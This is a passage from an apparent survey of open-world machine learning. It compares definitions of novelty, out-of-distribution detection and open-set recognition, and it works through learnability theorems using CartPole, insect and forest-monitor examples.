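Let $w$ be a state of the world. The agent has access only to an observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$, where the *perceptual operator* $\mathcal{P}$ represents its sensors and any processing before the data reach it. $E_t$ is the record of every world state the agent has experienced up to time $t$, whether or not it remembers them. A *dissimilarity function* $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A new state $\check{w}$ is then:

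- a *world novelty* if it differs from every experienced state by more than a threshold, so that $\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$;
- an *observation novelty* if the same holds for $\mathcal{D}_o$ and $\delta_o$, which compare the states as they appear through the sensors;
- an *agent novelty* if the agent treats the observation as novel, rightly or wrongly.

World novelties and observation novelties can occur separately. A transmission error in the picture of a familiar scene creates an observation novelty without a world novelty. An object may be only a world novelty if the agent can observe neither the object nor anything it affects.

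To find out whether a novelty matters, Boult and colleagues use *regret*, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best one:

$$\mathcal{R} = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*).$$

They apply the theory to CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent observes how the cart and pole are moving, but not the strength of gravity or the length of the pole. Before each move it simulates both pushes, using fixed values for everything it cannot observe. It then picks the push that should leave the pole closest to upright.

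Suppose the pole leans 1° to the right. With made-up numbers, the two pushes might lead to these angles:

| World | After a push to the right | After a push to the left | Better push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, which the agent simulates | 1.0° left | 3.0° right | Right |
| Stronger gravity | 0.5° left | 3.5° right | Right |
| Steady force on the cart towards the right | 2.6° left | 1.4° right | Left |

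Under stronger gravity, the agent predicts 1.0° after a push to the right, but the result is 0.5°. Boult and colleagues measure dissimilarity by the squared prediction error, averaged over many states. In this state the squared error is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.1 the new gravity is a novelty. The agent still chooses the better push, so its regret is zero. With the steady force, the agent also pushes right because its simulation omits the force, but this choice is wrong. Their measure counts a loss only when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. One bad push therefore doesn't count as a loss, but repeated bad pushes can cause either failure.

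The experiments followed this pattern. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length did not hurt the agent's performance, which surprised Boult and colleagues. A sideways force reduced performance, and a stronger force reduced it more.

By Holder and colleagues' definition, the change in gravity is not an open-world problem for this agent, because it does not degrade performance. It could be one for an agent that had memorised how long to hold each push. An agent that noticed the new gravity and stopped to relearn would correctly detect the change but do no better at the task. Holder and colleagues report that performance after a change in SAIL-ON did not depend directly on accurate detection. This weakens the case for making detection part of the definition, as both they and Langley do.

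Molineaux and colleagues object to defining novelty relative to an agent's experience. If the same change is new to one agent and familiar to another, researchers cannot use it to compare the two. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of the agent. In chess, the change may affect how the environment works, as when a capturing player also loses a piece, or how starting situations arise, as when rooks and bishops swap places. This definition is better for designing a fair test, but explaining why one agent failed and another passed still requires something like regret.

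They acknowledge that their approach has a weakness too, because a novelty's type can depend on how someone describes the environment. Under their formal rules, adding one wind speed for the whole CartPole world is an environment novelty, but giving the cart a new "sideways force" attribute is an object novelty. With only one cart, the two versions can behave identically.

Boult and colleagues also argue that no method for generating novelties can be complete, because the worlds and changes it can produce form a closed world by definition. For example, Molineaux and colleagues' language can generate infinitely many changes, but it cannot generate the loss of a GPS signal. Researchers can still run useful tests with such a generator, as long as the changes surprise both the agents and their developers.

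### How open the world has to be

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should go beyond robustness and be *antifragile*, meaning that it adapts quickly to a harmful event and handles it better the next time, as the immune system does. The CartPole agent is robust to stronger gravity but not antifragile, because the experience doesn't change it.

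Antifragility is a lot to ask, because learning from one change may not help with the next. Recovery from one infection, for example, may protect a person against the same infection later, but not against an unrelated one. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, imagines a drone in the Amazon that gets a spider's web tangled in a rotor and, on another occasion, flies into dense fog. Learning to avoid webs would not help it in the fog. Antifragility is a reasonable goal if changes recur or have something in common, but it is hard to measure when each change happens only once.

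Langley also argues that an open-world agent still has constraints. An agent that has to learn from little experience needs an *inductive bias*, or built-in limits on the explanations it considers. For the drone, Langley suggests building in the general forms of knowledge about the physical world (concepts, maps, skills and natural processes) and letting the drone fill in and revise the details, such as where the updrafts are.

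Langley wants agents to be able to change what they value, which most definitions don't require. If rotor damage puts part of the mission out of reach, the drone may have to adopt different values, as an injured Olympic runner might take up coaching. When objectives change in Zhou's account, the user chooses the new goal. Letting the agent choose would also make success harder to judge. In Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, for example, an agent that gave up the original goal would fail even if its decision was sensible.

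Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, distinguishes partially from fully open worlds. Xu argues that only a fully open world can test intelligence, because researchers who work with partially open ones may end up building skills for particular problems. This standard is hard to meet because, as Boult and colleagues' argument about closed lists implies, any prepared set of test changes is limited. Kejriwal and colleagues also see a conceptual problem in evaluating a system's response to the unexpected. SAIL-ON addressed this in practice by hiding the changes from the agents' designers, which makes a test surprising but not fully open. Xu accepts that closed and partially open worlds remain useful if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems.

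### The "Knightian blindspot"

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning neglects unexpected events partly because its mathematics leaves them out. They build on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk*, which people can measure with probabilities, and *uncertainty*, which they cannot. Lehman and colleagues relate Knight's uncertainty to "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody has thought of.

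Their main example is reinforcement learning, where researchers usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots,$$

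where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lehman and colleagues object to several assumptions that usually come with this set-up:

- **The world stays the same.** The agent meets the same environment in use as in training.
- **The distant future hardly counts.** With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward or disaster 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004.
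- **Each episode starts afresh.** A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly faster pays nothing for this in the next episode.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues argue that somebody still has to specify in advance how the world may vary. In meta-learning, for example, a researcher chooses the range of tasks the agent trains on.

They add that optimising for anticipated conditions can make a system more fragile. An aeroplane that carries just enough fuel may do slightly better on ordinary flights, but spare fuel gives the pilot more options when something unforeseen happens. They also do not expect neural networks to solve the problem by generalising. Suppose a new kind of mushroom has a cap size and thickness between those of known edible kinds. A network may well classify it as edible, whereas a careful agent would leave it alone.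 OOD detection might flag the mushroom, but the agent would still need to know what to do next, which depends heavily on the situation.

Lehman and colleagues cite evolution as evidence that greater robustness is possible. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there. Evolution produces many different forms of life, and the ones that cannot cope die out, whereas machine learning usually trains a single system on situations that people have anticipated. The comparison is less persuasive for individual agents, and Holder and colleagues want one agent to recover by itself. Evolution continues even when whole species die out, and people notice only the successful invaders.

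The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that a caveman had no basis for estimating when somebody would invent the graphics processor. Friedman's approach does not cover this example, because a caveman could not have conceived of a graphics processor.

The success of large models is a more serious challenge to the argument of Lehman and colleagues, because training on a large part of the internet may leave few really new situations. They accept that these models are useful in many open-world situations and call the models' failures "a moving target". Their evidence of fragility dates from early 2025 or before, but the large drop that Singh and colleagues measured in 2026 suggests that unannounced changes still cause trouble for agents.

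Lehman and colleagues also suspect that unknown unknowns may be impossible to treat mathematically at all. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* that part of the problem can be. Their agent estimates the value of every state it knows about. When it reaches a state it was unaware of, it adds that state and gives it the average value of the known ones. If the known values are 2, 4 and 6, the new state starts at 4, and the agent corrects this estimate with later experience.

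Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's total loss compared with the best possible policy. For a large number of episodes $T$, the bound grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on the average loss per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes that unknown states are very probably no more valuable than the average known state. Without this assumption, the agent might neglect a state worth 10 because it initially estimated the state's value at 4.

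The agent also returns to its starting point after every episode, so it can eat the wrong mushroom many times while it learns. The world and the agent's possible actions never change, and the agent only discovers more of what was already there. Molineaux and colleagues would see no novelty in this problem because there is only one environment, but Boult and colleagues can count a newly discovered state as a novelty.

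*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) deals with missing probabilities instead of missing states. Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The agent knows only that arm 1 pays out between 10% and 80% of the time and arm 2 between 40% and 45%, and that an opponent may be setting the odds. A standard Bayesian agent must first assign probabilities to the possible odds, and its choice of arm can depend on them. An infra-Bayesian agent works with the ranges directly and chooses arm 2, because its worst case is 40%, compared with 10% for arm 1. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 has paid out more often so far, since the opponent may be luring it. But someone must list the arms and set the ranges in advance, so the agent would not consider a third arm that nobody had noticed.

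## How surveys arrange the terms and where they disagree

Several surveys organize these terms, usually by treating one as the broadest category and placing others under it, but they differ on which term is broadest. Open-set recognition, for example, falls under OOD detection in one survey and under open-world learning in another. Surveys are good evidence of how researchers use a term, though they can't settle what it ought to mean.

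### OOD detection as the umbrella

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, group five tasks under the name in their title: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. (This is Kaiyang Zhou, not the author of the open-environment article.) In all five, a system looks for inputs that do not fit some reference. Four questions separate the tasks:

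- Does the system look for new classes, or for familiar classes that look different?
- Do the reference data contain one class or several?
- Does the system also have to classify the familiar inputs?
- Does it train first and meet test inputs later, or receive all the data at once?

Suppose a system is trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then tested on all ten digits. In novelty detection it only has to flag 6 to 9, while in open-set recognition it also has to classify 0 to 5. Outlier detection has no separate training phase, so the system might receive a set of images that are mostly 3s and pick out the few that differ. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one group, and the deviation may be a new class or a scratch on a familiar product.

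For ordinary classification, the answers to these questions are the same for OOD detection and open-set recognition, and Yang and colleagues say that the two tackle the same problem. The differences they list are mostly in research practice. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while those in OOD detection take the unknowns from other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, such as collected examples of "other" things, because they want a guaranteed bound on open space risk. OOD detection allows such data and covers more kinds of task, including classifying images with several labels.

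In this scheme, OOD detection is one of the five tasks, and "generalized OOD detection" covers all five. A reader who drops "generalized" could wrongly conclude that the scheme makes outlier detection a kind of OOD detection. Yang and colleagues treat zero-shot learning, novel class discovery and open-world recognition as related topics outside generalized OOD detection. But they apply "open-world assumption" to their five tasks and to some of those related topics, so "open world" is the wider term even in a survey organised around OOD detection.

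Their notation for the arrival of new classes is also too broad. They call this "semantic (label) shift" and write it as $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, where $P$ and $P'$ are the distributions before and after the change. The formula is true of the autumn outbreak in the forest, where a known disease spread from 10% to 40% of plots. They require OOD inputs to have labels outside the training set, so they clearly don't mean to include such outbreaks. But someone who applied the formula literally would make the monitor reject a familiar disease because it had become common.

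Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, place the tasks side by side without choosing one as the umbrella term. Their survey shares an author, Yixuan Li, with the one by Yang and colleagues, but the two draw some of the boundaries differently. Salehi and colleagues treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with only one known class, and say anomaly detection differs because the training data may contain unnoticed anomalies. A monitor that is trained to recognize three diseases and only has to flag a fourth is doing what Yang and colleagues call multi-class novelty detection. This task has no obvious place in Salehi and colleagues' scheme, where novelty detection has one known class and open-set recognition also requires naming the known classes.

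### Open-world learning as the umbrella

Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) group the same five tasks under "open-world learning" in *Novel Class Discovery*. Open-set recognition therefore falls under a different umbrella term, although the task itself is the same. They also describe covariate shift as a change in the definition of the known classes, but that is closer to the usual definition of concept drift.

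They write that their own subject, novel class discovery, does not belong to open-world learning, because the system receives the new classes in a separate, unlabelled collection, alongside labelled examples of known classes. It only has to sort the new collection, not detect it. Their table of the domains in open-world learning nevertheless has a column for novel class discovery. They suggest seeing it as an extension of open-world learning, for use after a detector has found the new inputs.

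*Open-world Machine Learning: A Review and New Outlooks* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes novel class discovery the middle step of open-world learning. The system first rejects unknown inputs, then groups them into new classes, and finally adds these classes to the classifier. Open-set recognition and OOD detection are ways to do the first step. In the paper's example, a self-driving car meets a deer, which was not among its training classes. The car slows down or stops, creates a class for the new object and learns that class from one or a few examples.

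The two positions on discovery are closer than they seem, because they start from different data. In novel class discovery as Troisemaine and colleagues define it, someone has already separated the new classes from the old, and the methods they review assume that the number of new classes is known. In the three-step process, the rejection step has to separate them, and it makes mistakes. A method that sorts a clean collection of five new diseases may do much worse on a buffer of rejected examples, many of which belong to known classes. Results on novel class discovery therefore may not carry over to open-world learning. Generalized category discovery is a closer match, because the system also has to tell known classes from new ones. Troisemaine and colleagues place it halfway between the two fields.

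*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* also has three parts, but the third is continual learning, which covers more than adding classes. It combines the field's aims in one quantity, which a system should make as small as possible:

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(K;Z) + \gamma\, I(U;Z).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Z$ is the model's internal representation of it, $K$ is the label among the known classes and $U$ is the label among the unknown ones. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. Mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The first term favours a compact representation, and the second keeps what the model needs to identify known classes. The third penalises information about unknown classes, which is meant to prevent overconfident answers on unknown inputs.

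That penalty works against discovery. Let $U$ indicate which of two new pests damaged a plot. If $I(U;Z)$ fell to zero, the representation $Z$ would contain no information about $U$, and no clustering method could tell the two pests apart using $Z$ alone. Discovery and rejection can therefore need different representations, even when both are counted as part of open-world learning.

The surveys also disagree about how OOD detection differs from open-set recognition. Zhu, Ma and colleagues write that OOD detection focuses on separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, while open-set recognition also tests accuracy on the known classes. Yang and colleagues expect both to preserve that accuracy. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) says that a learner in open-set recognition has unlabelled data from the setting where it will be tested and can adapt to the new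 class it finds there. Yang and colleagues instead describe a system that trains first, and they discourage the use of extra data. A comparison of two "open-set" methods for the forest could therefore be misleading if only one of them had already seen unlabelled readings of the pest.

### The names are still merging

The tutorial by Valdenegro-Toro treats "open set" and "open world" as synonyms, and it also does not clearly separate feature shift from label shift. In its definition of feature shift, new classes may appear, or familiar classes may look different, while the label distribution stays the same. But a new class that makes up part of the data necessarily changes the label distribution. The tutorial's definition of OOD detection then describes inputs with new labels as label shift. A new disease therefore counts as both kinds of shift, although they have different remedies.

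Other recent papers combine the terms in their own ways:

- *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) has "open-world" in its title and "open-set" in its subtitle. It describes an assistant that has to recognise concepts specific to its user and give new ones an identity. The paper points out that open-set methods usually stop at "unknown", so its own "open-set" task is closer to what Bendale and Boult called open-world recognition.
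- *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting texts into categories, adds the name "open-set learning and discovery" for a task in which new classes gradually appear in the test data. It treats zero-shot learning and open-set learning as responses to different kinds of distribution shift, whereas Zhou lists new classes and changing distributions separately.
- *Open Horizons* (2025) defines open-world learning as classifying familiar inputs, rejecting OOD inputs as unknown, and adding new classes over time. Here "OOD" in effect means "from an unknown class".
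- *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), which classifies monuments by style, places OOD detection within "open-world classification".

Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, note that the literature names these tasks inconsistently. In one of their examples, a system that recognises horses sees a breed that was missing from its training photographs. Hojjati and colleagues call the new breed a novelty but not OOD, because they reserve OOD for inputs outside all the training classes, and the animal is still a horse. Valdenegro-Toro counts missing breeds as OOD. Yang and colleagues count only new classes as novelties, so the breed would qualify only if the classes were breeds. A new strain of blight is the equivalent case for the forest monitor. Whether the monitor should report "blight" or raise an alarm depends on whether the strain needs a different treatment, and that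 can't be determined from any of these definitions.

### Seven events in one forest

The table below applies the founding definitions to seven events. It uses Zhou's definition for open-environment machine learning, the theory of Geisa and colleagues for OOD learning, and the definition by Holder and colleagues for open-world AI. For unseen classes, it uses the definition by Parmar and colleagues, which covers any class missing from training. In the last event, the monitor can also order a plot to be sprayed, and a supplier changes the spray without telling anyone.

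| Event | Open-environment machine learning | Learning with unseen classes | OOD learning | Open-world AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disease with a description but no training examples | No, because it is known in advance | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A disease that nobody has described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it arrives suddenly and performance drops |
| One change of season | Yes, as a simple case | No | Yes | No, because it is gradual and expected |
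| Continuing drift | Yes | No | Yes, but with an inconsistency | No, because it is gradual |
| A lost sensor | Yes | No | Only in the version with several tasks | Disputed |
| A new objective | Yes | No | Only in the version with several tasks | No, if the user announces it |
| Spraying no longer works | Not listed, but the definition leaves room | No | Not directly | Yes, if performance drops |

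Sources disagree on whether the described disease counts as a known class. Zhou calls the classes in zero-shot learning known because someone has described them, while Yang and colleagues call them unknown because the classifier did not train on them. The definition of open-world AI covers conditions that the designers did not anticipate *or* that the training data did not cover. The described disease meets only the second condition, so whether it qualifies depends on whether one condition is enough. Even if it is, the disease must also arrive without warning and make the monitor perform worse. Not everyone would agree with the "yes" under OOD learning either, since Miyai and colleagues would call the disease in-distribution once the user had added its name to the list of classes.

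**The undescribed disease** is the only event that clearly belongs in all four columns, but the required response differs between definitions. Zhou wants the model to learn the disease, and a person may supply its name. Holder and colleagues also use a new disease in medical images as an example, but in open-world AI the agent has to adapt quickly and by itself. *OEBench* (2023), a study of open-environment problems in real data streams, groups new classes and outliers together and allows a system either to learn the class or to remove the outliers. If the monitor wrongly classifies the first cases of pest damage as outliers, removing them deletes the only evidence of the pest.

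All the definitions agree that the change of season to winter does not create a new class, but they disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial, because the goal of OOD generalization is for the system to keep answering. They suggest that OOD detection should flag inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A medical system might reasonably refuse images from an unfamiliar scanner, but a forest monitor that refused every winter reading would be useless for months. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) reports that open-set methods often make this mistake by labelling all OOD samples as unknown.

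If the pest arrives at the same time as winter, the monitor has to adjust to the winter signals of known diseases and still detect the pest. Researchers call this combination open-set domain adaptation. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* warns that ordinary open-set and OOD methods perform worse when the known classes have shifted too.

**Continuing drift.** The OOD column is inconsistent because Geisa and colleagues include continual learning in OOD learning but list streaming and online learning as in-distribution. Open-world AI excludes slow drift more clearly. Langley asks for changes that are both sudden and long-term, which would also exclude a single unusually cold day.

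According to *OEBench*, a developer can deal with vanished features by filling in the missing values. The monitor then receives as many numbers as before, and the change in features looks like a change in distribution. Suppose a temperature sensor used to read 10°, 20° and 30° equally often, and the disease was present in 60%, 15% and 0% of those cases, respectively. After the sensor fails, the developer fills in the average, 20°, every time. The disease is now present in 25% of the cases marked 20°, up from 15%, so the relation between inputs and labels has changed as well. A method that assumes covariate shift would miss this.

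Accounts of open-world AI disagree about changes to an agent's sensors. Langley includes them, but the formal framework of Molineaux and colleagues cannot express them.

Zhou's list does not include the effects of a system's actions, although Yuan and colleagues have extended the term to agents that act. In the theory of Geisa and colleagues, the evaluation distribution does not depend on the system's outputs. If a crop disease monitor ordered a spray that didn't work, the failure could appear only indirectly, as a rise in the share of diseased plots. A developer who interpreted this rise as label shift would correct the monitor's estimate of how common the disease is, but the monitor would keep ordering the same spray.

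### Nesting, overlap or separate axes

Neither "unseen class" nor "open-environment problem" contains the other, because the described disease is an unseen class but not an open-environment problem, and drift is an open-environment problem but not an unseen class. Drift also counts against Holder and colleagues' arrangement, which treats the other terms as specialisations of open-world AI.

OOD learning comes closest to being an umbrella term. It covers both diseases and, in the version with several tasks, all four of Zhou's changes. But the theory also formally includes ordinary learning, so saying that a problem falls under it conveys very little. The theory also leaves out the effects of actions, which are central to open-world AI.

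The terms in the table overlap because they describe different aspects of a problem, which are more useful to treat as separate axes. "Learning with unseen classes" specifies what changed. "Open-environment machine learning" also specifies what may change, but its main tasks add the condition that data keep arriving. "OOD detection" and "OOD generalization" specify how the system should respond, by refusing in the first case and answering in the second. "Open-world AI" specifies how suddenly the change comes and who has to deal with it. Several terms can fit the same event, such as a pest that arrives overnight, because it has a position on every axis.

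Yang and colleagues' scheme already works this way, since each of its five tasks is a combination of answers to four questions. The scheme covers detection tasks. If they had first asked whether the system later learns the new class, the scheme would have included open-world recognition and placed open-set recognition in a different branch.

The axes are not fully independent, as the lost sensor shows, and some neighbouring tasks are nested. Open-set recognition is a stage of open-world recognition, and one-class novelty detection is a limiting case of open-set recognition. Even so, a reader learns more about an experiment from a description such as "one unknown class appears suddenly in an unlabelled stream, and the system must reject it but need not learn it" than from any of the four names.

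## What can be proved under each definition

A theorem about learning has to specify what may change and what the learner can observe about the change. Problems that share a name can differ on both points, so a guarantee for one may not apply to another.

| Problem | What the learner sees of the change | What the theorems limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unknown classes | Nothing | How much of the accepted region lies far from the training data |
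| Rejecting unknown classes that have begun to appear | Unlabelled inputs, some from the new class | Missed cases of the new class, or the total error |
| OOD detection | Nothing | The total error on known and OOD inputs |
| Adapting to one new distribution | Usually unlabelled inputs from it | The error on the new distribution |
| OOD generalization | Labelled data from several related distributions | The extra error on the worst unseen distribution |
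| Learning from a stream | The loss after each prediction | The total loss compared with a competitor that may change |

### Rejecting a class without examples of it

Bendale and Boult prove that a system can limit its open space risk without knowing anything about the new classes. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the training examples. The result covers scores that fall as an input gets farther from the training data, and sums of such scores with non-negative weights. For any such sum, a threshold can be chosen that reduces the risk to any desired level, including zero. This is because each score has a threshold that confines its accepted region to the neighbourhood of the training data, and the accepted region of the sum lies inside the union of these regions.

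The theorem doesn't limit how many familiar inputs the system rejects. In the earlier example, the training examples of blight have readings of 4, 5 and 6. A monitor that accepts only readings from 3 to 7 has no open space risk, but it rejects every later case of blight outside this range. In their experiments, Bendale and Boult therefore treated some training classes as unknown and chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score.

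A second theorem covers systems that first compress the features with a linear transformation. Its guarantee is weaker because a small risk in the compressed space can correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions. Neither theorem covers every system that rejects inputs. For example, they don't cover systems that use the usual class probabilities, because the probability of the nearest class can approach 1 far from the training data.

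Because the theorems assume nothing about the new classes, they cannot limit how many cases of a new class the system will miss.

### When the new class is already in the data

A developer can prove more once the new class has started to appear in the data, even if nobody has labelled it. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples. The developer has a clean sample of known species only, and an unlabelled mixed sample in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the insects belong to new species, or "aliens". An anomaly detector trained on the clean sample gives stranger insects higher scores.

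Let $F_0(s)$, $F_m(s)$ and $F_a(s)$ be the shares of known, mixed and alien insects with a score of at most $s$. The mixed sample combines the other two groups, so the developer can work out the scores of the aliens by subtraction:

$$F_a(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\alpha)F_0(s)}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 10% of the mixed sample is alien, and 80% of the clean sample and 72.5% of the mixed sample score at or below some threshold. Then the fraction of aliens that score at or below it is $F_a = (0.725 - 0.9 \times 0.8)/0.1 = 0.05$. A system that raises an alarm above this threshold will catch 95% of the aliens, even though nobody has identified any of them, and will raise a false alarm for 20% of the known insects.

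With limited data, the developer has to allow for errors in the estimated shares. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the system catches at least a fraction $1 - q - \epsilon$ of the aliens if each sample contains more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1 - \sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

examples. Here $q$ is the share of aliens that the developer is willing to miss, and $\epsilon$ is the allowance for sampling error. To be 95% sure of catching 90% of the aliens, with $q = \epsilon = 0.05$, a developer needs about 7,900 examples per sample if half the mixed sample is alien, about 315,000 if a tenth is, and about 35 million if a hundredth is. This is a sufficient number, and smaller samples may work. In experiments on artificial data with at most 10,000 examples per sample, the system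 generally reached its target when aliens were common, but often missed it when they were rare and the samples small.

The developer can use an upper limit on $\alpha$ instead of its exact value if aliens tend to look stranger than known inputs, but setting the limit too high causes more false alarms.

The theorem limits only the share of aliens that are missed. If the anomaly detector scores aliens just like known insects, the threshold that catches 95% of the aliens also flags 95% of the known insects, and the guarantee still holds. The theorem also assumes that later aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. The proportion of aliens may change, but the guarantee doesn't cover a second new species that appears next year, which could escape detection.

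Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, a paper that Zhou co-wrote, limit the total error instead. They assume that the test distribution is a mixture,

$$P_{te} = \theta P_{kc} + (1 - \theta)P_{ac},$$

where $P_{kc}$ is the distribution of the known classes in the labelled data, $P_{ac}$ is the distribution of the new classes, and $\theta$ is the share of known ones. The system treats all new classes as a single class.

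Suppose a forest monitor has labelled plots with known diseases and unlabelled plots from this month, 20% of which have a new pest. It classifies 22% of the unlabelled plots as "new". It also classifies 5% of the labelled plots as "new", and false alarms at this rate should account for $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ of the 22 percentage points. The other 18 points must be pest cases, so the monitor misses 2 of the 20 points that have the pest. If it misclassifies 8% of the labelled plots, including the false alarms, its total error this month is $0.8 \times 8 + 2 = 8.4$%.

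Zhang and colleagues use the same subtraction to train the classifier. With $n_l$ labelled examples, $n_u$ unlabelled ones and $K$ known classes, the trained classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier of its kind by at most an amount that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K+1}{\sqrt{n_l}} + \frac{K+1}{\sqrt{n_u}}.$$

Quadrupling both kinds of data therefore halves this limit. The system also has to estimate $\theta$. In the experiments, a wrong estimate made the classifier worse, and underestimating $\theta$ did more harm than overestimating it. With half of the classes hidden, the method had the highest average F1 score on eight of nine datasets.

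*A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) extends the approach to arbitrary loss functions. It also adds a penalty because the subtraction can make the estimated risk negative on a finite sample.

The subtraction works only if the known diseases look the same as in the labelled data. An extended version allows some of them to become more common, but not to look different. If winter arrives with the pest, the changed readings of known diseases remain after the subtraction, and the monitor counts them as pest damage.

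The result also doesn't apply directly to a stream, as Zhou acknowledges. On the day the pest arrives, the unlabelled data from earlier weeks contain no cases of it, so the subtraction leaves nothing to learn from.

### When OOD detection is learnable

In the usual version of OOD detection, the developer has only data from the known classes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether a learning algorithm can still come close to the best possible detector. In their set-up, each *domain* $D$ consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of OOD inputs, whose classes are all unknown, and the share of OOD inputs in the test. The algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled examples $S$ of known inputs and chooses a detector from a family $\mathcal{H}$. OOD detection is *learnable* for a given collection of domains if some algorithm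 satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the collection, where $R_D$ is the expected loss on the test and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The loss can simply be 1 for each error, and the best detector may itself make errors.

Suppose known readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, OOD readings are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.8, and both are equally common. A reading between 0.8 and 1 is equally likely to be known or OOD, so any detector is wrong about half of these readings. They make up 20% of the test, so no detector errs on less than 10% of all inputs. This alone doesn't make the problem unlearnable, because an algorithm only has to match the best detector. The difficulty is that the best detector depends on how common OOD inputs are:

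| Share of OOD inputs in the test | Error if the detector accepts readings from 0.8 to 1 | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The training data contain only known readings and are the same in all three cases. However the detector classifies readings in the overlap, its error rates in the first and last cases add up to at least 20%. Its error rate is therefore at least 10% in at least one of these cases, while the best detector's is only 2%. More training data cannot close this gap of 8 percentage points.

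Fang and colleagues prove more generally that if the collection contains every possible domain, OOD detection is not learnable for any family that includes more than one way of dividing inputs into known and OOD. They also prove a similar result for the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how often a detector ranks a random known input above a random OOD one. The best ranking can depend on where the OOD inputs lie, even though AUC doesn't depend on their share.

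Fang and colleagues show that keeping known and OOD inputs from overlapping isn't enough to make the problem learnable for families of limited complexity, such as typical neural networks of a fixed size, if their detectors can accept infinitely many different inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it isn't enough even if the algorithm may choose any detector at all. Suppose the training readings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Both known and OOD readings may later fall between these numbers, and the training data do not show which are which. A detector therefore risks missing OOD inputs if it accepts readings in the gaps, and refusing known ones if it rejects them.

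Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a lower bound on the error. If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is OOD, then for every algorithm there is a domain without overlap where its expected error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or nearly that much. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%. A system that accepts every input errs on 10%, so in the worst case learning barely improves on accepting everything. Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable whenever some detector in the family makes no errors and the family is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

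Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of detectors is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible forms. With one known class, a detector that accepts the images it has already seen and rejects all others would eventually be right about nearly all images, but not in any realistic amount of time.

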